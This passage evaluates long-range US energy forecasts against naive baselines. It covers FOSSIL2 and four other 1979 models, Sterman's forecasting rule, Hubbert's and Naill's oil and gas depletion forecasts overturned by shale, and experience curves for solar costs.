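- **Demand.** Consumers save energy or switch to other fuels, which relieves the pressure on prices.
- **Supply.** Oil, gas, coal and electricity producers adjust their output, within existing capacity, and their prices until supply meets demand.
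- **Investment.** Higher prices raise the return on new wells, mines and power stations. Companies build them if they can find the money and satisfy environmental rules, and the new capacity eventually lowers prices.

These adjustments take time because people replace cars and furnaces only when the old ones wear out, and power stations take years to build. Naill and Belanger estimated that full adjustment to a change in oil and gas prices takes 15 to 30 years. Imports fill the gap during that time, which is why the department wanted the model.

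None of these loops makes demand grow. The model calculated total demand from energy prices and gross national product (GNP), and it took the underlying growth of GNP from another company's economic model. FOSSIL2 therefore modeled in detail what could restrain energy use, but did not model the main cause of its growth.

### Five models and the year 2000

*A Comparative Assessment of Five Long-Run Energy Projections* (Kydes and Pearson, 1979) compared FOSSIL2 with four other models. Kydes and Pearson, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wrote it for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The EIA specified assumptions about economic growth, population, environmental standards, key energy prices and the cost of new technologies, and each modeling team used the ones its model needed.

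The other four were structural models but not system dynamics models. PILOT, from George Dantzig's group at Stanford, calculated the path of economic growth that maximized consumption over the whole period. Alan Manne's ETA-MACRO joined a model of energy technologies to a small model of the economy. BNL/DJA linked Brookhaven's technology model to Dale Jorgenson's model of American industry. The EIA's LEAP calculated prices that would balance supply and demand across a network of fuels and uses. Producers in LEAP knew all future prices, whereas decision-makers in FOSSIL2 responded only to present and past conditions.

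The official figure for US energy consumption in 2000 depends on how the EIA counts hydroelectric, wind and solar power, which burn no fuel. The EIA used to count the fuel that a fossil-fuelled plant would have burned to make the same electricity. On that basis, its *Primary Energy Consumption Estimates by Source, Selected Years, 1949-2011* gives 98.8 quads for 2000. Since September 2023, the EIA has counted only the energy in the electricity itself, at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour (*Changes to the Monthly Energy Review (MER)*). This change lowered the totals for every year (*Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables*, 2024), and the EIA's *Primary Energy Overview* (2026) now gives 96.7 quads for 2000.

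The figure from the EIA's older method is the right one for scoring the 1979 projections. FOSSIL2's figure for hydroelectric and similar power in 1977 was 2.3 quads. The older method gives almost the same amount for that year, while the new method gives only 0.8 quads.

The three baselines below use only data up to 1978, taken from the yearly figures in the US Census Bureau's *Energy Supply and Disposition by Type of Fuel* (2003), which go back to 1949.

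| Baseline | Forecast for 2000, quads | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 1978 | 80.0 | −18.8 |
| Straight line, average yearly increase of 1950–1978 | 115.6 | +16.8 |
| Constant growth at the 1950–1978 average, 3.0 percent | 154.5 | +55.6 |

The next table gives the five models' skill scores against each baseline. A score above zero means the model was more accurate than the baseline.

| Model | Forecast for 2000, quads | Error | Skill against no change | Skill against straight line | Skill against constant growth |
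|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL2 | 119 | +20 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| PILOT | 129 | +30 | −1.57 | −2.22 | 0.71 |
| ETA-MACRO | 121 | +22 | −0.39 | −0.74 | 0.84 |
| BNL/DJA | 117 | +18 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.89 |
| LEAP | 122 | +23 | −0.52 | −0.90 | 0.83 |

All five models did much better than a naive forecast that assumed a constant growth rate, but none beat a straight-line forecast. BNL/DJA narrowly beat a forecast of no change, and the other four did worse than it.

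By 1979, constant growth was too easy to beat, although it would normally be the fairer baseline. Energy use had fallen in 1974 and 1975, and had grown by only 1.1 percent a year between 1973 and 1978. A forecast of no change would have looked absurd at the time, and it did well partly because energy use fell in the early 1980s. The straight line is probably the best of the three, because it follows a standard formula and a forecaster could have drawn it without any opinion about the oil embargo. Fitting the line by least squares to all the years from 1950 gives 118 quads, about the same as FOSSIL2.

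A different choice of dates would have given a far better forecast. A straight line through 1973 and 1978 reaches 98.8 quads in 2000, exactly the amount the US used. But a line through 1975 and 1978, which an analyst could have defended as the trend since the recession, reaches 139 quads. Nobody in 1979 could know which line to trust, so the first line's accuracy is not evidence for extrapolation as a method.

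Kydes and Pearson also reported projections for 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2005, which show that the result for 2000 was not a fluke. Across all five dates, the root mean squared error was 21 quads for FOSSIL2, the system dynamics model, and between 22 and 28 for the other four structural models. It was 18 for the straight line, 14 for no change and 50 for constant growth. FOSSIL2 was therefore slightly more accurate than the other structural models but less accurate than the straight line.

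The five projections for 2000 lay within 12 quads of one another, and actual energy use was 18 quads below the lowest. Kydes and Pearson had called the models' shared trends "robust" because models with such different structures produced them. They also reported no sign of an upper limit to energy use through the first quarter of the 21st century. According to EIA's *What's New* (2026), energy use reached a record 99 quads in 2007 and was 96 quads in 2025. Agreement among models that share an economic forecast, a set of prices and a generation of experts is weak evidence that they are right.

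### Why the models were too high

Most long-term forecasts from 1950 to 1980 of American energy use in 2000 were too high, and forecasters understated their uncertainty. They did not foresee how much more efficiently the economy could use energy in response to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Between 1978 and 2000, the American economy roughly doubled, while energy use rose by 24 percent.

FOSSIL2 included this response, since consumers in its demand loop save energy when prices rise, but the effect was too weak. Naill and Belanger later acknowledged that energy markets had proved more "elastic", or responsive to price, than anyone had thought possible. The 1979 projections assumed that energy would become steadily more expensive, but after inflation, oil was cheaper in 2000 than in 1979. The size of the error is more surprising because cheaper oil should have led Americans to use more energy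 than the models projected, and they used much less. Part of the reason was fuel economy standards and other new rules. People also kept using efficient machines they had bought while prices were high.

A breakdown by fuel shows where FOSSIL2 went wrong.

| Source | FOSSIL2 projection for 2000, quads | Outcome, quads |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| Nuclear | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| All energy | 119.1 | 98.8 |

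The forecasts for coal and nuclear power were together 21 quads too high, which accounts for the entire overshoot. The coal figure includes fuel for a synthetic oil and gas industry that was supposed to produce 3.7 quads by 2000 but hardly came into existence. FOSSIL2 also underestimated oil imports, which it was built to study. It projected about 18 quads for 2000, but net energy imports that year, most of them oil, were 25.

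The FOSSIL2 model did get one turning point right. The share of oil and gas in American energy rose from 56 percent in 1950 to about 76 percent in the early 1970s, then slipped to 72 percent in 1978. FOSSIL2 predicted that it would fall to 49 percent by 2000, and it fell to 63 percent. Extending a straight line from 1950 through 1978 would have given 86 percent, so the causal model was closer than the trend, although it predicted a decline more than twice as fast as the actual one. A forecast of no change from 1978 would have been closer than either.

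Forecasts like these can also change what they forecast. A government may respond to a projection of growing imports by raising efficiency standards or deregulating prices, and the growth then does not happen. FOSSIL2's builders wanted their model to influence policy in this way, and they believe it helped bring about the deregulation of oil and gas prices. This effect may explain some of the error, but not all of it. Nobody adopted a policy to stop the growth of nuclear power, and Carter's energy plan was meant to encourage the projected growth in coal.

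### Sterman's three-parameter rule

In 1986 Sterman approached the forecasts from the other side. Instead of asking how accurate they were, he asked whether a simple rule could predict what forecasters would publish. He gave the rule nothing except the past record of energy demand. It works in five steps:

1. Start with the perceived level of demand. This is a smoothed version of the reported figures, since statistics arrive late and contain noise.
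2. Compare it with a reference level, which is a longer-run average of perceived demand.
3. Divide the percentage gap between the two by the number of years over which the reference level adjusts. The result is the growth rate that recent history indicates.
4. Move the growth rate that forecasters believe in part of the way towards the indicated rate, because people don't change their minds at once.
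5. Bring the perceived level up to date, then compound it at the believed growth rate until the target year.

With P for the perceived level and R for the reference level, the growth rate in step 3 is

indicated growth = (P − R) / (R · T)

where T is the adjustment time of the reference level. It is one of three parameters. The others are the time needed to perceive demand and the time needed to accept a new trend.

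This example applies the rule to American data, using illustrative values rather than Sterman's estimates. It assumes that forecasters know current demand at once, that the reference level closes a tenth of its gap with current demand each year, and that forecasters close half the gap between the growth they believe in and the growth they see. The calculation starts in 1949, when forecasters are assumed to believe growth is 3 percent.

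| Year of forecast | Energy use, quads | Believed growth, percent a year | Forecast for 2000, quads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 54.0 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 1973 | 75.7 | 3.9 | 213 |
| 1978 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1983 | 73.1 | 0.9 | 85 |

Within ten years the forecast falls by 60 percent, going from far too high to somewhat too low, so the method predicts energy use poorly. But Sterman's version of it reproduced the history of published energy forecasts almost as well as possible, even though many of those forecasts came from complex models.

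A model with hundreds of equations can behave like a rule with three parameters, probably because people choose the model's inputs partly by looking at recent growth. In the Brookhaven comparison, FOSSIL2 and LEAP took the path of GNP as an input rather than calculating it. Modellers also had to judge how easily the economy could replace energy with labour and capital. Kydes and Pearson reported three runs of ETA-MACRO with different values for this ease of substitution, and a higher value gave lower energy use. If a modeller tries several reasonable values and keeps the one whose result looks plausible, the result will resemble what the modeller already expected.

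The agreement between the models and the rule also has a more charitable explanation. After 1973, higher prices slowed the growth of demand, and models that included prices were right to lower their forecasts. The rule's forecasts fell too, because it extrapolated the slower growth. The two could therefore agree even though only the models included the cause. Sterman's test can't fully separate these explanations, because it compares outputs and has no data on how modelers chose their inputs. But it does mean that one shouldn't count a complex model's forecast as independent confirmation of the trend until one knows where its inputs came from.

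### Keeping FOSSIL2 in line

George Backus co-wrote the 1977 evaluation of Carter's plan with Naill, and Jeff Amlin runs the company that owns a successor to FOSSIL2. They say FOSSIL2's forecasts became the reference for justifying national energy policy, so new results had to keep the basic character of earlier "official projections", and new information on costs and resources could not change the results dramatically. The analysts adjusted the model by adding constants, and the extent of the adjustments sometimes depended on "how adamant a Congressman was".

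Backus and Amlin say this led the analysts, for example, to play down the end of nuclear power construction, which was then unthinkable, and to overemphasise high growth rates in tiny amounts of solar energy. The first example is directly relevant to the projection for 2000, in which nuclear power was too high by a factor of two. We can't tell how much of that error came from the model's equations and how much from the politics, since nobody published the unadjusted run. The 1979 figure therefore measures how well an institution forecast with a model, and may be an unfair measure of system dynamics itself.

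The two insiders still argue that the model was valuable because it trained analysts' intuition and showed how the effects of a policy shift over time. A model can correctly estimate the difference a policy makes even if it is wrong about the level of energy use. For instance, in the 1979 plan, analysts used FOSSIL2 to estimate that decontrolling oil prices and a few smaller measures would cut oil imports by about 2 million barrels a day in 1990. The government decontrolled prices in 1981, but nobody can score the estimate like a forecast, because nobody knows what imports would have been in 1990 without decontrol. The same problem applies to the insiders' report that large oil companies used a variant, FOSSIL79, to limit their ventures in synthetic fuels. If they did, they drew a better conclusion from the variant than readers of the official FOSSIL2 projection would have.

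FOSSIL2 later became IDEAS, which added "optimized" consumer decisions, and the department used it until after 1995. A second descendant, ENERGY2020, dates from 1981 and mostly serves states, provinces and companies. Its users went further in separating the forecast from the model. They adjust secondary parameters, within their estimated error, until the model reproduces history exactly. A client can also specify the future exactly, up to 2050, and use the model only to examine how policies would change it. Backus and Amlin think negotiation over this reference case is inevitable and better done openly.

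### Oil prices against a random walk

Energy projections require a forecast of the oil price, and assuming no change is a serious alternative to other forecasts. Traders can store oil or buy it for later delivery, so if everyone knew that the price would double, they would buy now and push it up. If prices followed a random walk, the best forecast would be the current price.

The Department of Energy built a world oil model in 1981 and linked it to FOSSIL2. The 1983 plan used three scenarios with different assumptions about economic growth, OPEC's behaviour and supply from other countries. According to Naill and Belanger, the projected oil prices for 2000 ranged from $36 to $80 a barrel in 1982 dollars. American refiners paid about $28 a barrel for imported oil in 1983 and about $17 in 2000, also in 1982 dollars.

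| Forecast made in 1983 | Price in 2000, 1982 dollars | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28 | +11 |
| Lowest official scenario | 36 | +19 |
| Highest official scenario | 80 | +63 |

Even the lowest scenario has a skill score of about −2 against a no-change forecast. The actual price was below all three scenarios, each of which had it rising. One target year is weak evidence, though. Oil was unusually expensive in 2008, at more than $40 in 1982 dollars, and the lowest scenario's figure for 2000 would have been closer to that price than the no-change forecast.

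After prices fell, the department sharply lowered its projections in the plans of 1985 and 1987, as Sterman's rule would have done. A structural model that has to be given a new oil price path every two years is following the market, regardless of how its equations represent depletion.

### Official projections since FOSSIL2

The EIA now makes its long-term projections with the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), a large structural model that follows orthodox economics rather than system dynamics. It publishes them in the *Annual Energy Outlook* and periodically compares old editions with what happened. The latest comparison, the *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), covers editions since 2005. It found the same error as in 1979. Projected energy use was too high across editions because actual use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s.

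The retrospective compares projections only with outcomes, not with a simple forecast. On the new accounting, total US energy use was 98.1 quads in 2005 and 96.3 in 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 2 percent. Any projection that rose over the period did worse. This is stronger evidence against structural modelling than the result for 2000, because by 2005 modellers had seen energy use grow more slowly than the economy for thirty years.

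The EIA replies that its projections are not forecasts. Its main case assumes that laws stay as they are and that tax credits expire on schedule, and it takes economic growth and oil prices from outside the model. New laws have generally reduced the energy needed per unit of output, so the main case usually overestimates how much is needed. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic also reduced demand. This is a reasonable defence of the model, because Congress can use a projection under current law to see what will happen if it does nothing, and the projection would be less useful if the EIA guessed what Congress would do. But the explanation makes the projections look worse as forecasts, because if the EIA knows that new laws usually reduce energy use, its error has a predictable direction, and a reader could improve the projection by subtracting the average error of past editions.

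Electricity prices and nuclear generation stayed close to the projections or slightly below them, apart from surprises involving individual nuclear plants. Coal use fell faster than projected, and wind and solar power grew faster.

The largest surprises on the supply side were in oil and gas. Production rose much faster than projected once companies learned to extract both from shale, and the United States went from being the world's largest oil importer to a net exporter of petroleum. The EIA publishes a projection that assumes larger resources and faster technical progress to cover such possibilities, but in some years actual gas production exceeded even that. In 1979, all five models projected an uninterrupted decline in domestic oil and gas production.

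## Oil and gas depletion: growth curves, feedback models and shale

The five models of 1979 projected falling domestic output because they assumed that Americans were using up a limited stock of oil and gas. Two earlier forecasts make the same assumption and are simple enough to analyze. In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert drew a bell-shaped curve for American oil production, and in 1972 Roger Naill, who later developed FOSSIL2, built a system dynamics model of American natural gas.

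### Hubbert's curve for oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from the fact that American crude oil output had risen by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. No finite resource can support that growth for long. Yearly output has to begin at zero and eventually return to zero, and the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced, so knowing that total leaves little freedom in drawing the curve.

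Hubbert drew his curve from past output and an estimate of the total oil that would ever be produced. He took another geologist's figure of 110 billion barrels for oil under land, raised it to 130 billion because recent production suggested it was low, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Producers had extracted 52.5 billion of these 150 billion barrels by the end of 1955. Hubbert drew the rest of the curve by hand and found that it had to peak at about 1965. When he raised the total by 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970. Output in the lower 48 states did peak in 1970, at 3.4 billion barrels.

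Hubbert's method is only partly trend extrapolation, because its ceiling on total production comes from geology. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that his forecast also assumed the technology and the estimates of total recoverable oil of the time. He considered better recovery methods, but expected them to come too slowly to move the peak and thought they would mainly make the later decline more gradual.

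### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Hubbert needed the geologists because production data alone could not have given him the total. In later work he used the logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the small growth model, for cumulative production Q:

(1/Q) · dQ/dt = r · (1 − Q/K)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of Q. Its plot against Q is a straight line that starts at r and falls to zero at the ceiling K. Early data all lie near the left end of this line, so they determine r quite well. The forecaster has to extend the line far to the right to find K, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error in K.

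Suppose we measure the growth rate twice, once near the start and once when Q has reached a fraction f of the ceiling, and each measurement may be off by a fraction e of r. In the worst case the slope is off by

relative error in slope = 2e / f

If the measurement error e is 5 percent and f is 10 percent, the error in the slope can be 100 percent. The estimated line may then be flat, which implies an infinite ceiling. At the midpoint, where f is 50 percent, the same measurement error changes the slope by at most 20 percent.

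Both curves below start with 2 billion barrels produced. One has a ceiling of 200 billion barrels and a growth rate r of 8.0 percent, and the other has a ceiling of 400 billion and a growth rate of 7.84 percent.

| | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output, year 10 | 4.40 | 4.35 |
| Cumulative output, year 20 | 9.53 | 9.41 |
| Cumulative output, year 30 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
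| Year of peak output | 57 | 68 |
| Peak output per year | 4.0 | 7.8 |

For thirty years the curves stay within about 1 percent of each other, yet one peak is nearly twice as high as the other.

The peak dates differ much less than the peak heights. Peak output equals r · K/4, where r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling on total production. Doubling the ceiling at a given growth rate therefore doubles the peak, but delays it by only about ln 2/r years, or roughly nine years at 8 percent growth. Because a forecaster can get the date nearly right with a badly wrong ceiling, Hubbert's success with 1970 is weaker evidence for his estimate of the total than it seems.

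### Naill's model of gas discovery

Naill (1972), in *Managing the Discovery Life Cycle of a Finite Resource*, wanted to derive the rise and fall of production from the decisions of producers and consumers. The model has two stocks, gas still to be discovered and proven reserves, and two main loops:

- **Discovery.** As companies use up the easiest prospects, each new cubic foot costs more to find. Exploration then pays less, so companies invest less in it and discover less.
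- **Demand.** When reserves fall relative to production, producers charge more in new contracts. The average price follows after a delay, and consumers buy less. Sales revenue also pays for exploration, which is what lets the industry grow in its early decades.

Naill set the growth of potential demand at 6.57 percent a year, as an input from outside the model. He also included the federal price ceilings that followed a 1954 Supreme Court decision. When prices are held down, consumers want more gas and companies explore less.

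The total amount of gas was also an input to Naill's model. He set it at 1,040 trillion cubic feet for the lower 48 states, an estimate Hubbert had made in 1969 from the falling amount of oil found per foot drilled. Hubbert's 1956 gas curve had used a lower figure, 850 trillion, from the geologist Wallace Pratt. Naill knew of rival estimates of 2,000 trillion or more and also ran the model with the total doubled.

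| Forecast | Total, trillion cubic feet | Peak year | Peak output, trillion cubic feet a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | 850 | about 1970 | 14 |
| Naill, price ceilings continue | 1,040 | 1980 | 22 |
| Naill, price ceilings end in the 1970s | 1,040 | 1978 | 24 |
| Naill, price ceilings continue, doubled total | 2,080 | 1990 | 44 |

Doubling the total resource in Naill's model doubles the peak and delays it by ten years. The logistic formula gives almost the same delay, ln 2/0.0657, or 10.5 years. Although the model includes prices, delays and investment decisions, it responds to a change in the total resource much as Hubbert's curve does.

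Naill offered these runs as the logical outcome of policies and did not claim to predict the future. But he also concluded that the time of decline was "remarkably insensitive" to small changes in the model's parameters, a claim about timing that can be checked against events.

### Before and after shale

Hubbert's text gives no peak heights for oil, but logistic curves through his 1955 figures (cumulative production of 52.5 billion barrels and annual production of 2.42 billion) peak close to the dates he drew. The curve peaks in 1964 if total production is limited to 150 billion barrels, and in 1972 if the limit is 200 billion. The table compares these curves with official crude oil output in the lower 48 states, in billions of barrels a year.

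| Year | Output | Curve, ceiling of 200 | Curve, ceiling of 150 | No change from 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1970 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1980 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1990 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 2000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 2010 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 2020 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Over the five dates up to 2000, the curve with the higher ceiling has a skill score of 0.76 relative to a forecast of no change, which is excellent for a forecast 45 years ahead. Constant growth at the previous decade's rate, nearly 4 percent a year, would have reached 13 billion barrels in 2000. But the curve with the lower ceiling of 150 billion barrels, which was Hubbert's own estimate, scores −0.7. His reputation rests on the higher ceiling, which he had introduced to show how little an error in his estimate would matter.

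Hubbert's forecast for gas was less accurate. He predicted that output would peak at 14 trillion cubic feet, but it passed that level in 1963 and reached a peak of 22.6 trillion in 1973. His date was close, but his estimate of peak output was far too low.

Naill's model put the peak in gas output five to seven years too late, at nearly the right height. Getting the height nearly right was a modest achievement, since output was already 21.7 trillion cubic feet in 1970, the last year of his data. The model's main success was predicting that growth would end. Continued growth at 6.57 percent a year would have given 41 trillion in 1980, when actual output was about 20 trillion. But the decline it predicted was much too steep. With price ceilings in place, the model had domestic gas essentially exhausted by 2000. Congress began to lift the ceilings in 1978, so that run's assumption did not hold,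 but the run without ceilings also had output falling quickly after 1980. Actual output in 2000 was again about 20 trillion. A forecast of no change from 1970 would have stayed within 30 percent of actual output every year until 2010.

Then the decline reversed. Geologists had long known that shale and similar dense rocks held oil and gas, but little of it flows into an ordinary vertical well. In the 2000s companies combined two older techniques, drilling sideways along the rock layer and pumping in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Gas output passed its 1973 record in 2011 and is now over 40 trillion cubic feet a year. Crude oil output passed its 1970 record in 2018.

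Including 2010 and 2020 lowers the oil curves' skill scores to −1.8 and −3.3. MarineLink, reporting that combined oil and gas output was about to pass its 1972 peak, wrote that the rise had "confounded" Hubbert's forecast. The rise did contradict the decline he forecast, but he had forecast the 1970 peak fourteen years ahead. By the end of 2024, companies had extracted roughly 235 billion barrels of crude in the lower 48 states and about 1,600 trillion cubic feet of gas nationwide. Both amounts exceed either forecaster's main estimate of how much would ever be produced.

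### Tests on artificial oil histories

Before shale, researchers could not check their estimates of the total resource, because nobody would know the true figure for decades. Sterman and Richardson (1985), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Methods for Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, avoided this problem by simulating a world whose total they knew. Their system dynamics model generated two centuries of data on exploration, prices, technology and production. They then applied two estimation methods to the simulated data up to various dates.

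One estimation method was Hubbert's. The program tried many ceilings for cumulative discoveries, fitted a logistic curve for each, and kept the ceiling with the best fit. The other method, used by the US Geological Survey, was geologic analogy, which multiplies the area of unexplored rock by the yield expected from experience elsewhere and allows for future improvements in recovery. *Modeling the Estimation of Petroleum Resources in the United States* (Sterman, Richardson and Davidsen, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, repeated the test with a model of the lower 48 states.

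| Simulated region and true total, billion barrels | Data up to | Hubbert's method | Geologic analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2,700 | 1980 | 5,500–6,500 | 3,280 |
| World, 2,700 | 2000 | about 3,000 | about 3,500 |
| United States, 228 | 1955 (Hubbert), 1959 (analogy) | 165 | over 500 |
| United States, 228 | 2000 | 213 | about 290 |

Hubbert's method did better once depletion had begun to slow growth, about twenty years before peak production. It was useless before then, because the best-fitting ceiling was infinite on world data up to 1970 and on American data from before 1940. The slope argument gives reason to expect this. Geologic analogy was still closer in the world test in 1980, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the date of the forecast.

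Sterman and colleagues concluded that Hubbert's accuracy "was no fluke", because the simulated history reproduced both his estimate and the Survey's overshoot. In 1962 a Survey geologist had put the American total at 590 billion barrels. The experiment explains how a simple curve could be more accurate than a detailed geological study, because geologists kept expecting new rock to yield as much as the old, while the curve responded directly to slowing growth.

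But the result depends heavily on the assumptions built into the simulations. The researchers fixed the amount of oil in the ground, at 550 billion barrels in the American case, and assumed that technology could never recover more than half. They gave both methods perfect data. They also chose how long geologists took to notice falling yields, ten years in the world model and fifteen in the American one. A longer delay makes geologic analogy overshoot more. Sterman and Richardson called for tests with data from other models to see whether the results could be replicated.

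The model's projections for the American oil industry were also inaccurate, even before shale. In *Revisiting Classic Energy Models for Evolutionary System Insights*, Forrest compared them with events some twenty years later. The model projected that output would fall to 1.7 billion barrels in 2000, but actual output was 2.5 billion (which seems to include liquids separated from natural gas), even though the price of oil was only half what the model assumed. Forrest suggests that computer processing of seismic data and better ways of locating oil had made investment more productive than the model allowed. For 2020 the model projected 0.74 billion barrels, less than a fifth of actual crude output.

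Shale also makes the Survey's ridiculed estimate of 590 billion barrels look more plausible. Recent EIA estimates put the US oil still recoverable with existing technology at more than 300 billion barrels. Adding past production gives over 500 billion, which is closer to the Survey's figure than to Hubbert's. This doesn't vindicate the Survey's method, which wrongly assumed that conventional drilling would keep finding as much oil per foot. Some of the remaining oil may also never be worth extracting. But in an experiment that set the true total at 228 billion, such a high estimate could only be an error.

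### Technology and the fixed total

Hubbert and Naill both assumed that geology alone fixed the recoverable total, but it also depends on technology. Hubbert's own paper contains a counterexample. Oil output in Illinois peaked soon after 1905, declined for about 25 years, and then rose to a much higher peak in 1940, because seismograph exploration had begun in 1937. Hubbert explained this correctly and expected a third cycle there, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole. National output later peaked, declined and rose to a higher peak, as it had in Illinois.

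Naill's model included feedback but still made the same mistake. To test a great advance in extraction technology, such as underground nuclear explosions, he kept exploration costs low until almost all the gas was gone. Simulated output peaked at 26 trillion cubic feet in 1983 and then collapsed, and he concluded that better technology would make the eventual shortage more severe. That follows if technology only empties a fixed stock faster. The later American oil model let research raise the recoverable share, but its builders still had to set the upper limit.

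A larger constant would not have fixed these forecasts. Naill's run with 2,080 trillion cubic feet includes enough gas to cover all US production to date, but its output reaches 44 trillion cubic feet in 1990, when actual output was under 19 trillion. Much of the extra gas became recoverable only after 2000, so a model that makes it available from the start puts the boom decades too early.

Modellers still fix the total amount of recoverable oil in advance. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (Nakaya and Matsushima, 2025) uses a feedback model of world oil in which production can only subtract from a published estimate of the recoverable resource, and it projects a peak around 2041. A modeller could let the total grow with prices and technology, but would then have to estimate how much oil techniques not yet in use will release. Modellers could not have estimated this for shale from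 the earlier production record.

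## The cost and growth of solar, wind and batteries

Solar power looked easier to forecast than shale oil and gas, because its cost had been falling since the 1950s and a forecaster only had to judge whether the fall would continue. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Yet most energy models projected much slower progress than this record suggested.

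### Two rules for falling costs

The simplest rule is that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Researchers call this a generalized Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Solar modules (the panels without their mounts, wiring and electronics) became about 10 percent cheaper each year from 1980 to 2013. Extending that trend for ten years from the 2013 cost of $0.82 a watt gives 0.82 × 0.9¹⁰, or $0.29 a watt in 2023.

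The experience curve, also called Wright's law, uses production instead of time. Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In symbols,

cost = c₀ · (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production, Q₀ and c₀ are its starting value and the starting cost, and b is the experience exponent. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated b at 0.38. Each doubling therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, which is a fall of 23 percent. Suppose a module costs $1.00 a watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts (GW) of them. At 800 GW, three doublings later, it costs 0.77³, or about $0.45.

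To predict the cost in a particular year from the curve, a forecaster first has to forecast production. Cumulative production reaches 800 GW, the level that corresponds to that price, in about six years if it grows by 40 percent a year, but in 22 years if it grows by 10 percent.

When production grows by a constant percentage each year, the two rules give the same answer. If the logarithm of cost falls by a each year and the logarithm of cumulative production, Q, rises by r, then cost is proportional to Q^(−a/r), which is an experience curve with b = a/r. The engineer Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the estimates of Lafond and colleagues roughly agree.

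| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost, a | Yearly rise in log cumulative production, r | a/r | Measured exponent, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The rules give different forecasts once growth in cumulative production slows. With b at 0.38, cost falls by 12 percent a year while cumulative production grows by 40 percent a year, but by only 3.6 percent a year once that growth drops to 10 percent. Under the constant-rate rule, cost keeps falling at the same rate.

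The experience curve's claim that experience lowers costs is uncertain, even though the curve looks more like a causal model than a time trend does. Lower prices also raise sales, so part of the measured relationship may run from cost to production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others that favours the plain time trend, because it found technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

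### How energy models treated solar

Energy modellers tried to do more than either rule. They wanted to project how much solar power people would build as well as what it would cost, and each of these affects the other. The models that did this differ in kind:

| Model | Kind | How it determines investment |
|---|---|---|
| TIMER (the energy part of the Dutch model IMAGE) | System dynamics | Investment shifts gradually towards cheaper technologies |
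| En-ROADS | System dynamics | Investment responds to costs and policies, with delays |
| MESSAGE, DNE21 | Optimization | The model finds the plan with the lowest total cost |
| REMIND, WITCH | Optimization | The model finds the plan that gives people the most economic welfare over time |
| E3ME-FTT | Simulation outside system dynamics | Investors choose among technologies, and past choices affect later ones |

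An optimization model calculates what a well-informed planner should build. Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2017), who built a version of E3ME-FTT, argue in *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* that such models are unsuited to technologies whose future depends on their history. A modest early subsidy can help one technology become dominant, and they say only a simulation that runs forward from past conditions can represent this. This is a good reason to simulate, but it does not show that simulations forecast solar better.

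Many modellers put experience curves into their models, which created a reinforcing loop. More production lowers the cost, and the lower cost raises demand. A small calculation shows how sensitive this loop can be. Suppose demand would grow at a rate a₀ if costs stayed constant, and each 1 percent fall in cost adds ε percent to demand. In steady growth, costs fall at b times the growth rate g, so

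g = a₀ + ε · b · g, and therefore g = a₀ / (1 − ε · b)

With b at 0.38 and a₀ at 5 percent, growth is 8 percent a year if ε is 1 and 21 percent if ε is 2. Raising ε from 2 to 2.2, a change well within the error of most estimates of demand, raises growth to 30 percent. If ε is above 2.6, the equation has no sensible solution because the feedback grows without limit.

Optimization makes the problem worse when the model has perfect foresight. Building expensive solar plants now makes later ones cheap, so the least-cost plan may be to build them faster than any real industry could. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes how modellers prevented this by limiting how fast solar could grow and by setting floor costs, below which its cost could never fall. Some limit on growth is reasonable, since factories and power lines take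 time to build. But modellers had little evidence for the values they chose, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. Both constraints can only make solar grow more slowly or cost more in the models.

Projected costs also depend on the form of the learning rule. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, shows that different assumptions about how learning spreads between regions and product types give very different costs at the same learning rate. A modeller who adds a realistic feedback loop must therefore choose several numbers, and the projection depends heavily on them.

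### Projected and actual costs, 2010 to 2020

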